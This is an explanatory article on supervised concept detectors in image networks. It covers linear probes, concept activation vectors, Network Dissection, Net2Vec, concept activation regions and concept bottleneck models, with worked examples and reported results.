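# Supervised concept detectors inside deep networks: training them and reading concepts in images and datasets

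## What is a concept detector, and what can its output tell us?

A concept detector is a function, trained with human labels, that takes the internal activity of a neural network and returns a score for one nameable property, such as "striped" in a photograph or "bone spur" in an x-ray. Researchers use detectors to find out what information a network holds at a given stage of its processing. They also design some networks to compute their answers from these scores. Concept detectors are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how to describe the workings of neural networks in terms people understand. Most research on them concerns networks that process images.

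### Layers, activations and scores

A neural network is a sequence of functions, called layers. The first layer takes in the pixels of an image, each later layer takes in the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a probability for each of 200 bird species. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of filters (also called units), and each filter produces a grid of numbers whose positions correspond roughly to regions of the image. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier that much of this research examined, has 256 filters. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches and keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. An additional token, the CLS token, gathers information about the whole image.

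Each training image has a task label, which gives the output the network should predict, such as a bird's species. Task labels don't specify what the network's intermediate layers should represent. In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name and label in an input, and a concept label records whether, where or how strongly the concept occurs. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, points out that the interesting concepts are mostly those missing from the network's output, such as body parts in a network that detects pedestrians.

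A concept detector maps activations to a concept score. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, give a typical formula. For an image x, they average each filter's grid into a single number ā, multiply it by a weight w that training has fixed for that filter, add up the products and a constant b, and pass the sum through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

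score(x) = σ(b + w₁ā₁ + w₂ā₂ + … + w_K ā_K)

For example, suppose a layer has only two filters, and their averages for a photograph are 2.0 and 0.5. With weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a score of about 0.82. A detector that scores each position separately, instead of averaging, produces a map that can show where in the image the concept lies.

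Schwalbe's definition requires the function to be simple, for instance linear, so that it adds little complexity to what it is supposed to explain. Simplicity also matters because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a sufficiently flexible detector can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even where the activations contain no information about the concept.

### Kinds of concept label, and three datasets

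The format of a concept label limits what a detector can learn to report. A whole-image label for stripes records only that they appear somewhere in the image. A pixel label, or mask, marks the region they cover. A graded label gives a value on a scale, such as how far the space in a knee joint has narrowed.

Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset") has the broadest range of concepts. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) assembled it from five existing collections and merged their vocabularies so that each label corresponds to an English word. It holds over 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The paper's counts for these six categories add up to 1,376, presumably because some words fall into more than one category. Scenes and textures have only whole-image labels. The other categories have masks,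 and one pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is very uneven, with a colour appearing in 59,250 images on average and a scene in 38.

CUB, the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, originally annotated with 312 binary attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The 112 attributes used in research on concept detectors come from *Concept Bottleneck Models* by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020). Because the original annotations were noisy, they took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled "black wings". They then kept the attributes that occur in at least ten species. A processed label therefore describes the species, and the photograph may not show the feature. A detector could in principle reproduce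 these labels perfectly by recognising the species, without detecting the features themselves.

The third dataset comes from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows patients who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues use 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, where each data point is one knee at one visit. The task label is the overall severity of the disease on a four-step scale. The concepts are 10 graded clinical findings, including bone spurs, joint space narrowing and hardening of the bone at particular places in the knee. They discarded eight other findings because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. Here the concept labels do belong to the individual image, so two knees with the same severity can differ in their concepts.

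### Reading a finished network, or building the concepts in

Concept detectors fall into two families, which *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) calls post-hoc and explainable-by-design. In the post-hoc family, the researcher fits a detector, called a probe, to the activations of a trained network whose weights stay fixed. Because a probe changes nothing in the network, it doesn't reduce task accuracy, and it is the only option when nobody may alter the model. In the explainable-by-design family, the detectors are part of the network and learn along with it. The best-known example is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts the concepts first and computes its answer from their scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction more generally, between post-hoc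 methods, which need a separate explainer for a finished model, and self-interpretable networks, which produce prediction and explanation together.

Both families need concept labels, unlike methods that search the activations for recurring patterns and leave people to name them. For example, Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), from 2019, groups image segments with similar activations and treats each group as a concept.

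The idea is older than the deep networks researchers now apply it to. Parikh, Kovashka and colleagues (2012) trace work on learning to predict colour and texture types to Ferrari and Zisserman in 2007. Two papers from 2009 then used attribute scores as a step in a larger task. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for properties of a face or its photograph, each on at least 500 examples with the property and 500 without. On images held back from training, their accuracy ranged from 64% for "wavy hair" to 95.5% for "color photo". Another classifier compared the scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, which reduced the error rate on a standard benchmark by 24% relative to the best earlier method. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes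 by between-class attribute transfer*, recognised animals for which the system had no training images by using descriptions based on 85 attributes. They collected over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal to test the approach.

Kumar and colleagues computed their attribute scores from hand-designed measurements such as edge strength and colour intensity. Koh and colleagues recount that neural networks trained to predict answers directly from pixels soon overtook such systems in accuracy. For some years, working through nameable concepts seemed to reduce accuracy. When researchers returned to the idea, they built detectors that took a network's own activations as input. Bau and colleagues matched single filters to labelled concepts in 2017. A year later, Fong and Vedaldi trained weighted combinations of filters, and Been Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), the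 direction in a layer's activations that separates examples with a concept from examples without it.

### Measures of a detector's performance

To evaluate a detector, researchers compare its output with concept labels on images held out from training. For yes-or-no labels, they first choose a threshold above which a score counts as "present". Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 of them striped, and the comparison gives the following results.

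| | Detector marks as striped | Detector does not mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not striped | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true-positive rate is the share of striped images that the detector marks (80 out of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of unstriped images that it marks (45 out of 900, or 5%). Accuracy is the share of all images on which the detector and the label agree (935 out of 1,000, or 93.5%). F1 leaves out the 855 unstriped images that the detector correctly left unmarked. It is twice the number of correct detections, divided by the sum of twice the correct detections, the false positives and the missed striped images, which gives 160 / (160 + 45 + 20), or about 0.71.

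When a concept is rare, accuracy overstates how well a detector works. Labelling every image in this test set "not striped" would give 90% accuracy, with a true-positive rate and an F1 of zero. The processed CUB attributes are similarly rare, with about one positive label for every nine negative ones on average. Koh and colleagues report an average concept error of 9.3% for a linear probe on an ordinary bird classifier and about 3% for their bottleneck models. Always answering "absent" would give an error of roughly 10% at that ratio, so the probe's 90.7% accuracy is much weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy and F1 also change with a concept's prevalence (the share of images that contain it), while the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same as long as the striped and unstriped images themselves remain of the same kind.

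For pixel labels, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU): the number of pixels that both the detector and the label mark, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If the label covers 40 pixels, the detector marks 50 and they share 30, the union is 60 and the IoU is 0.5. Bau and colleagues add up intersections and unions over the whole dataset before dividing, while Fong and Vedaldi also report a value for each image. The results can be quite different. If a second image has a union of 240 pixels and no overlap, the pooled IoU is 30/300, or 0.10, but the average of the two images' IoUs is 0.25. Thresholds also vary. Bau and colleagues call a filter a detector if its pooled IoU exceeds 0.04, which is a modest overlap, but they found that the threshold hardly affected the ranking of networks. For graded concepts, Koh and colleagues use the root-mean-square error to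 measure the typical distance between score and grade.

### Three claims that a reading may support

Suppose a network classifies animals, and a detector for "striped" attached to one of its middle layers gives a high score to a photograph of a zebra. People may take this reading as support for any of three claims:

- The concept is in the image: the photograph shows stripes.
- The layer encodes the concept: its activations differ between striped and unstriped images in a way that a simple function can pick up.
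- The network uses the concept: its answer depends on that information.

The claim that stripes are present is about one photograph. A single score is not enough to determine whether a layer encodes stripes, because that claim covers many photographs. Whether the network uses stripes depends on what happens after the layer where the detector sits.

An image can contain a concept that the layer does not encode, and the layer can encode a concept that the network does not use. Suppose a zebra stands so far from the camera that its stripes are a few pixels wide. A person who enlarges the photograph can see them, but the layer blends neighbouring pixels and produces nearly the same activations as it would for a grey donkey, so it does not encode the stripes. If the zebra stands close by, the detector separates it easily from the donkey. But if every zebra in the network's training data stood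 in dry grass, the network may have learned to answer "zebra" from the grass and the outline of the body. A researcher can test this by erasing the information about stripes from the activations. If the network's answer stays the same, the network does not use the stripes even though the layer encodes them.

Experiments show this gap between encoding and use. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites Ravichander and colleagues, who found that a probe can read out a concept very accurately even when the network's task does not require it, and Elazar and colleagues, who found that removing a property from the activations often leaves a model's predictions unchanged. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same gap in an image network. They trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles in artificial pictures, fitted linear probes for the count,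 and copied activations from the network's run on one picture into its run on another to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes read the count from the objects' tokens with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the object tokens, but copying just one of these tokens could change the answer from one to two.

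That last result also means that a weak probe reading doesn't prove that the network ignores a property. The experiment covers only one trained model and very simple pictures, and the property it tracks is the task label itself. But if a network can leave even the label it was trained to output unused in some of the tokens that encode it, there is little reason to assume that it uses concepts such as stripes or bone spurs wherever a detector finds them.

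A good test result also does not by itself show that the layer encodes the concept, because a detector can succeed by responding to something that merely accompanies it. For example, a "striped" detector that actually responds to dry grass would pass many tests. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes probes deliberately built to exploit such accompanying features, which were nearly as accurate as ordinary probes.

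Keeping the claims separate helps to locate a fault. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) compares the accuracy of probes with that of the models' own answers to distinguish perceptual from cognitive failures. Roughly, if probes cannot detect a concept in the activations, the fault is probably in what the model takes in from the image. If they detect it easily but the model still answers wrongly, the fault is more likely in what happens afterwards.

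A network can also use a concept that doesn't cause the outcome it predicts. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. A network can rely on a score for swelling when it grades an x-ray, and correcting that score can improve the grade, but reducing the swelling itself would not improve the patient's arthritis.

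## How is a detector trained on a network whose weights are fixed?

Training a probe is an ordinary classification exercise, except that the inputs are a network's activations instead of images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, set out the version that most later work follows. To train a detector for "striped", a researcher takes these steps:

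1. Collect images that show stripes, and a set of counterexamples, usually random photographs.
2. Choose a layer, run every image through the network and record that layer's activations.
3. Fit a classifier that separates the activations of the striped images from those of the counterexamples.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on labelled images held back from training.
5. Repeat from step 2 at other layers.

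The image sets can be small. For one experiment, Kim and colleagues used a search engine to collect 30 images per concept. The concept doesn't have to appear among the network's task labels or in its training data, so an analyst can choose a new concept after the network is trained.

The held-out test in step 4 is essential because layers have so many activations. Kim and colleagues flatten a layer's grids into one long list, with a separate number for every filter at every position. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) report in *FastCAV* that this list has 100,352 numbers for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They train each detector on 60 concept images and 60 random ones. With so few images and so many numbers per image, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the images were grouped at random. Perfect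 accuracy on the training images is therefore no evidence that the layer encodes the concept.

Comparing detector accuracy across layers shows roughly where a concept becomes readable. In the networks that Kim and colleagues examined, detectors for colours were accurate at every layer, while detectors for objects and other complex concepts were more accurate in layers closer to the output. They treat these accuracies as a lower bound on the information in each layer, since a linear detector can miss information that a more flexible one would find.

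### The linear detector and its weight vector

Write a for the list of m activations that a layer produces for one image. A linear detector is again a weighted sum plus a constant:

s(a) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_m a_m + b

Logistic regression, one of the standard ways to fit it, turns s into a probability p = σ(s) with the sigmoid function. It then looks for the weights and the constant that minimise this loss, where y is 1 for a concept image and 0 for a counterexample:

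loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ(w₁² + … + w_m²)

The sum runs over the training images. A striped image adds 0.11 to the loss if the detector assigns it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the detector assigns it 0.1, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher sets its strength with λ. Without this term, the loss would have no minimum whenever a flat boundary separates the training images perfectly, because larger weights would always push the probabilities closer to 0 and 1.

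Many studies instead use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which labels the examples t = +1 and t = −1 and replaces the logarithms with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t·s). The loss is zero for an example that lies on the correct side of the boundary with a margin of at least 1 (t·s ≥ 1).

In both cases the boundary consists of the points where s = 0. It is a line with two activations, a plane with three, and a hyperplane with more, and the weight vector w is perpendicular to it. The earlier two-filter detector has weights of 1.5 and −1 and a constant of −1, so the points (2/3, 0) and (2, 2) both lie on its boundary. The step between them is (4/3, 2), and 1.5 × 4/3 − 1 × 2 = 0, so moving along the boundary leaves the score unchanged. Moving in the direction of w raises the score fastest. Because w points towards the activations of examples with the concept, Kim and colleagues named it a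 concept activation vector, or CAV. They scale it to length 1 because they use only its direction.

That direction depends on both the concept images and the counterexamples. If the counterexamples are random photographs, the CAV for "striped" may partly separate close-up textures from ordinary scenes. Kim and colleagues also train relative CAVs, which use images of related concepts as counterexamples. A relative CAV for stripes separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, so it better reflects what distinguishes stripes.

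### Single filters as detectors

Network Dissection, published by Bau and colleagues in 2017, involves no training. They asked whether single filters already behave like concept detectors. For each filter, they find the activation level that only 0.5% of positions across all of Broden exceed. They enlarge the filter's grid to the size of the label masks, mark every position above that level, and compute the pooled IoU between the marked region and each concept's masks. They name the filter after the concept with the highest IoU, if that passes the 0.04 threshold.

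To check Network Dissection's names, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 images that activated a filter most and asked whether a phrase described the highlighted patches. They compared only filters for which people had agreed on a human-written description. In the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, the raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's names and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37% to Broden's vocabulary, whose colours and textures fit only a minority of the filters in that layer. A filter that responds to something Broden doesn't label scores badly, even if its meaning is clear to a person.

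They also tested whether single filters are special by using a random rotation to mix the outputs of the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth layer into 256 new ones. A rotation loses no information, and the network would give the same answers if the next layer were adjusted to suit. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Nameable concepts therefore match the network's own filters far more often than they match arbitrary directions.

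A trained linear detector gives the same scores after such a rotation if its weights are rotated along with the activations. So the 80% fall reflects how concepts are distributed across filters, and it doesn't mean that the rotated layer encodes fewer of them.

### Weighted combinations of filters

Fong and Vedaldi doubted that each concept generally has its own filter, because a layer usually has far fewer filters than the network has concepts to represent. Their method, Net2Vec, learns a weight for every filter in a layer. It learns one set of weights to mark the region a concept covers and another to decide whether the concept occurs in the image.

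For regions, they keep Network Dissection's activation level T for each filter and compute, at every position,

M = σ(w₁[A₁ > T₁] + w₂[A₂ > T₂] + … + w_K[A_K > T_K])

where A is the filter's activation at that position and each bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The detector marks the position if M exceeds 1/2, which happens when the weights of the filters above their levels add up to more than zero. Suppose three filters have weights of 2, 1 and −1.5. A position where the first and third are above their levels has a sum of 0.5 and belongs to the region. Where the second and third are above theirs, the sum is −0.5 and the position stays unmarked. If one filter has a weight of 1 and all others have 0, the formula reduces to a single-filter detector, which makes the two methods directly comparable.

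Most concepts cover a small part of an image, so a detector could get a low average error by marking nothing. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi weight the pixels in the loss. If a concept covers 5% of the image on average, its pixels get a weight of 0.95 and the rest get 0.05. They train and test the region detectors only on images that contain the concept, so the results don't measure how often a detector would mark a "dog" region in a picture without a dog.

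A detector that predicts only whether a concept is present drops the activation levels and uses the score formula given earlier, which weights each filter's average. Training draws images with and without the concept equally often. Accuracy is measured on a validation set with equal numbers of both, where guessing would be right half the time.

The two versions produce different vectors for the same word. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the region weights for "dog" are most similar to those for "cat" and "horse", while the presence weights for "dog" are most similar to those for "muzzle" and "paw". This makes sense because a photograph of a dog usually contains a muzzle, and a label for the whole image doesn't specify which of the two a detector should respond to.

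Fong and Vedaldi then compared learned combinations of filters with single filters in all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 682 concepts for locating regions and 1,189 for detecting presence. The table shows the share of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single filter on validation images.

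| AlexNet layer | Regions (pooled IoU) | Presence (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

These shares include ties and don't show the size of the gain. Even for colours, combinations did up to four times as well as single filters. The presence comparison may be slightly unfair to single filters, because Fong and Vedaldi refitted the filter with the largest weight in the full combination, and another filter might have done better alone. They trace most of the exceptions to concepts with very few training examples or to very small objects, so the falling shares in the region column don't necessarily mean that single filters become sufficient in later layers.

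For most concepts, the information is spread over several filters. To find out how many, Fong and Vedaldi refitted the fifth-layer detectors using only the filters with the largest weights. Accuracy at detecting whether a concept was present levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept. For marking the concept's region in an image, 8 filters were enough for materials and object parts and 16 for whole objects, but colours needed 128 of the 256. Filters also respond to more than one concept. One in the fifth layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Failing to find a "horse" filter is therefore weak evidence that the layer doesn't encode horses.

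The results partly agree with Network Dissection. For 82% of the region concepts in the fifth layer, filters that segmented a concept well on their own also tended to receive larger positive weights in the combination. Learned detectors rely heavily on the filters that Network Dissection would have picked, and add others that improve the result.

Later methods differ mainly in what the detector takes as input. A Net2Vec-style region detector uses the same weights at every position, which Schwalbe notes can be implemented efficiently as a 1×1 convolution. A CAV on flattened activations has separate weights for each position. Some researchers average the grids first, as Net2Vec does to detect whether a concept is present, which reduces memory use but discards the concept's location.

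### Classifier weights or a difference of means

It is possible to obtain a CAV without fitting a classifier. One averages the activations of the concept images, averages those of the counterexamples, and subtracts the second average from the first:

v = μ_concept − μ_random

FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, averages the network's activations for the concept images and subtracts the average for all the images. The resulting vector has the same direction as if only the average for the non-concept images were subtracted, but a different length. Across a range of image classifiers, FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster than training a linear SVM, and its detectors performed similarly.

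Schmalwasser and colleagues also work out when the two approaches should agree. A classical linear classifier, the Fisher discriminant, has the weight vector

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_concept − μ_random)

where Σ describes how the activations scatter around the average of their own group. If they scatter equally in all directions, Σ⁻¹ only rescales the vector and w points the same way as the difference of means. If they scatter more in some directions than in others, the classifier's weights turn away from the noisy ones. The link to SVMs is that an SVM gives the same solution as a Fisher discriminant fitted only to the examples that determine its boundary, and with very many activations this includes most of the examples.

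An example with two filters shows the effect of uneven scatter. Suppose the first filter's activation is the amount of stripes plus the brightness of the photograph, and the second filter's is the brightness alone. Brightness varies between photographs but is the same on average with and without stripes. Subtracting the second activation from the first leaves exactly the amount of stripes, so a good classifier has weights close to (1, −1). The difference of means is (1, 0), because adding stripes changes only the first activation. The classifier's weights are better for detecting stripes, but the difference of means better describes how the activations change when stripes appear, which matters for adding the concept to the activations or removing it.

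Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same trade-off in trained networks. They created pairs of images that differed only in one concept, by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, brightening x-rays of hands, or changing one part of a computer-generated bird. They used the shift in activations between the two images of a pair as a reference direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, another standard image classifier, and on all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the reference than the SVM's weights were. The SVM, as expected, was better at separating images with the concept from those without it. The SVM's weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If one activation becomes a thousand times larger, its weight shrinks accordingly, although the concept now moves that activation further. Rescaling the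 activations before training reduced this problem, but the difference of means was still closer to the reference.

The difference of means has a weakness too, because it picks up other properties that tend to accompany the concept. If the striped photographs in the example above are also brighter by 0.5 on average, the difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5), which includes a brightness component. The classifier can keep its weights of (1, −1), which still cancel out brightness. So the advantage that Pahde and colleagues measured depends on concept images and counterexamples that match in other respects, and random photographs often don't match.

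### How much the vector varies with the random counterexamples

Refitting the detector with a new batch of random photographs as counterexamples gives a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, calculated this variation by keeping the concept images fixed, repeatedly drawing N random counterexamples, and adding up the variances of the vector's components. The total falls roughly in proportion to 1/N.

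The difference of means has a variance of σ²/N in each component, because the average of the concept images never changes and the other average is taken over N independent draws. For logistic regression, Wenkmann and Garreau show that the weight vector w_N converges to a limit w_∞ as N grows, and that √N(w_N − w_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. Their result assumes, among other things, that such a limit exists and that the random images surround the average of the concept images on all sides.

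They raised N from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The 1/N pattern appeared in several image classifiers, including ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and in models for text and tables. Using ten times as many random images reduces the variance tenfold, but the typical deviation, which is the square root of the variance, shrinks only by a factor of about 3.2.

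The formula covers only the variation from the random images. The limit w_∞ still depends on which concept images the researcher chose, and adding more random images cannot make up for a poor choice. For example, using 30 close-ups of zebras to represent "striped" will produce a very stable vector for zebra skin instead of stripes in general.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means, with as many random images as resources allow, to get a stable vector. On tabular data, this method's vectors varied least for a given amount of computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau also found that the various methods produced very similar CAVs, which seems hard to reconcile with the results of Pahde and colleagues. But they compared the methods only with one another, not with a known concept direction, and they say their analysis can't determine which method works best in practice.

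Their advice is different for the TCAV score, which is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the CAV raises the class's output. Averaging the scores from several CAVs, each trained on a moderate number of random images, works better than increasing N, because the variance of a single score often stopped falling as N grew. The score counts only whether the output rises for each image, so when the step has almost no effect, a tiny change in the CAV can change whether the image is counted.

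### Graded concepts

Many concepts, especially in medicine, come in degrees. A pathologist who grades breast cancer looks at how large and irregular the cell nuclei are, and a yes-or-no label for "large nuclei" would discard most of that information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier with a linear regression. If c is the measured value of the concept in an image, they choose the vector v that minimises

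Σ (c − v·a)²

over the labelled images. The resulting regression concept vector points in the direction in which the predicted value rises fastest, such as towards larger nuclei.

Graziani and colleagues tried this on a network that distinguishes tumour from healthy tissue in microscope images. The concept labels came from a separate dataset in which annotators had outlined the nuclei. They computed the average area of the nuclei, their elongation and several measures of texture from 300 image patches. They judged each fit by R², the share of the variation in the concept that the regression captures, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

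Almost all the concepts were readable from the early layers, with one exception being the Euler coefficient, a measure of shape that depends on the number of holes. Its R² varied widely between repetitions and averaged about zero, so the researchers concluded that its vectors might be random directions. Like a classifier, a regression returns a vector whether or not the layer encodes the concept. R² is therefore used to test whether it does, as held-out accuracy is for yes-or-no concepts. R² must also be measured on held-out images, because a regression with more activations than patches can usually match the training values exactly.

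### Concepts that no flat boundary separates

All these detectors assume that a flat boundary, or a single direction, captures the concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives an example in which this assumption fails. A network classifies tigers, lions, zebras and cows, and its last hidden layer places each kind of animal in its own cluster. The concept is stripes, which only the tigers and zebras have.

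Suppose the layer has two activations, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these clusters from the other three, so the network can classify the animals. But no line separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones. The midpoint between tigers and zebras is (0, 0), the same as the midpoint between lions and cows. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so the striped clusters must have the same average score as the unstriped ones. If a line separated them, both striped scores would be positive and both unstriped scores negative, so the averages would differ.

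Crabbé and van der Schaar's alternative classifies a point by its closeness to labelled examples. It measures closeness with a kernel κ(h, h′), a function that is large when two points are close together and small when they are far apart. A common choice is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the points and γ sets how quickly κ falls as d grows. The concept density at a point h is the average of κ between h and the concept examples, minus the average between h and the counterexamples. With γ = 1 and one example per animal, the average of κ at the point (0.9, 0.9) is 0.49 for the striped examples and 0.03 for the unstriped ones. The density is 0.46, so the point counts as striped.

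Comparing each new image with every example is slow when there are many examples, so in practice Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a support vector classifier with the same kernel, which needs only some of the examples to classify a new image. The concept activation region is the set of points that this classifier marks as having the concept, and it may consist of several separate pieces. A region has no single direction, so methods that take a step along a CAV need a substitute for that direction.

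Concept activation regions were substantially more accurate than linear concept activation vectors (CAVs) on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and the CUB bird images. Each detector was trained on 200 positive and 200 negative examples and tested on a balanced set of 100. The difference was largest in the layers near the output, which have fewer activations, making it harder for a flat boundary to separate the examples.

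However, the advantage on CUB is hard to interpret. The processed bird attributes describe the species, and layers near the output tend to group each species into a cluster, so a detector that can mark several separate clusters could score well without detecting any feature of the wings. A curved boundary is also not always necessary. In a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel to detect the five standard grades of the disease, and the detectors were 90% to 100% accurate on held-out patients.

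## How does a concept bottleneck model route its prediction through detectors?

In a concept bottleneck model, unlike a network with a probe attached, the answer depends on the detectors. Koh and colleagues write the model as

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g takes an image x and returns one score for each of k concepts. The label predictor f takes these k scores and returns the task prediction ŷ. Because f has no other input, the image can affect the prediction only through the scores. For the knee x-rays, g reduces a 512 × 512 pixel image to 10 numbers, and f grades the disease from those numbers.

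Almost any image classifier can become a concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues resize one layer to k neurons and add a loss that trains each neuron to match the labels for one concept. The layers up to and including this one become g, and the rest become f. In their bird model, f is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the 112 concept scores. In their x-ray model, f is a small three-layer network. Training requires concept labels, but the trained model predicts from the image alone.

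### Independent, sequential and joint training

L_Y is the loss on the task prediction, and L_C is the loss on the concept scores, summed over all concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to fit g and f to images x with concept labels c and task labels y. Each sum runs over the training images.

- Independent training fits g by minimising Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f by minimising Σ L_Y(f(c), y). The label predictor learns from the true concept labels, although it will later receive predicted scores.
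- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then freezes it and minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y). The label predictor learns from the predicted scores, including their errors.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

The weight λ controls the tradeoff between task accuracy and concept accuracy. If λ is small, training can move a score away from its concept label whenever that improves the task prediction. If λ is zero, the model is an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer. If λ is very large, training pushes the scores to match the labels as closely as possible, and the result approaches sequential training.

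Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high on validation images, which was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The concept losses' combined weights differ by less than this hundredfold gap, because L_C is a sum over concepts. With 112 bird concepts, λ = 0.01 gives the concept losses a combined weight of 1.12. The same λ would give them a combined weight of only 0.1 with the 10 x-ray concepts.

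### Task and concept accuracy in the original experiments

The table shows the errors on held-out images that Koh and colleagues reported in 2020. It gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) for the knee x-rays (OAI), where the severity grade runs from 0 to 3, and the share of wrong answers for the birds (CUB). The concept errors in the last row come from linear probes on the standard network.

| Model | OAI task RMSE | CUB task error | OAI concept RMSE | CUB concept error |
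|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |

The bottleneck did not reduce task accuracy on the x-rays, where the sequential and joint models were slightly better than the standard network. It did reduce accuracy on the bird photographs, where the error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's for the joint model and 6.5 points higher for the independent model.

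The bottleneck's concept scores were more accurate than the probes on both datasets. On CUB, the average F1 was 0.92 for the bottleneck and 0.77 for the probes, so the advantage isn't just due to the concepts being rare. The advantage is unsurprising because training adjusted much of the bottleneck network to fit the concept labels, whereas a probe uses activations from a network trained for another purpose. The x-ray result is more informative because only the x-ray labels are specific to each image.

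Concept labels can also reduce the number of training images a model needs. On the x-rays, a sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the standard network trained on all of it. There was no such gain on CUB. To see when one should expect it, Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which every relationship is linear. They compared the two models' excess error, the part that comes from having limited training data. With many training examples, they found

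(excess error of independent bottleneck) / (excess error of standard model) ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where d is the number of input values, k the number of concepts, and σ_Y² and σ_C² the variances of the noise in the task labels and concept labels. With 100 inputs, 10 concepts, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. If the concept labels are as noisy as the task labels, it rises to 0.55. The bottleneck helps because only k weights have to be learned from the noisy task labels, instead of d.

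### Changing a score by hand

An intervention replaces a concept score by a chosen value and recomputes the prediction. Suppose a simple label predictor grades a knee by

grade = 0.3 + 0.8a + 0.5b

where a is the narrowing of the joint space and b the size of a bone spur. If the detectors return a = 2 and b = 1, the grade is 0.3 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.4. A radiologist looks at the x-ray and decides that the narrowing is only 1. With a = 1, the grade falls to 1.6.

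A correct intervention can still make the prediction worse. Suppose the detector also underestimated the spur, and b should be 2. With both values corrected, the grade would be 2.1. The original grade of 2.4 was off by 0.3 because the two mistakes partly cancelled out. Correcting only a leaves the grade off by 0.5.

On average, however, interventions helped considerably. Koh and colleagues simulated them by replacing the model's predicted concept values with the dataset's labels, so no radiologist took part. They first ranked the x-ray concepts by how much correcting each one improved the grade prediction on validation images. Correcting the top two reduced the task RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

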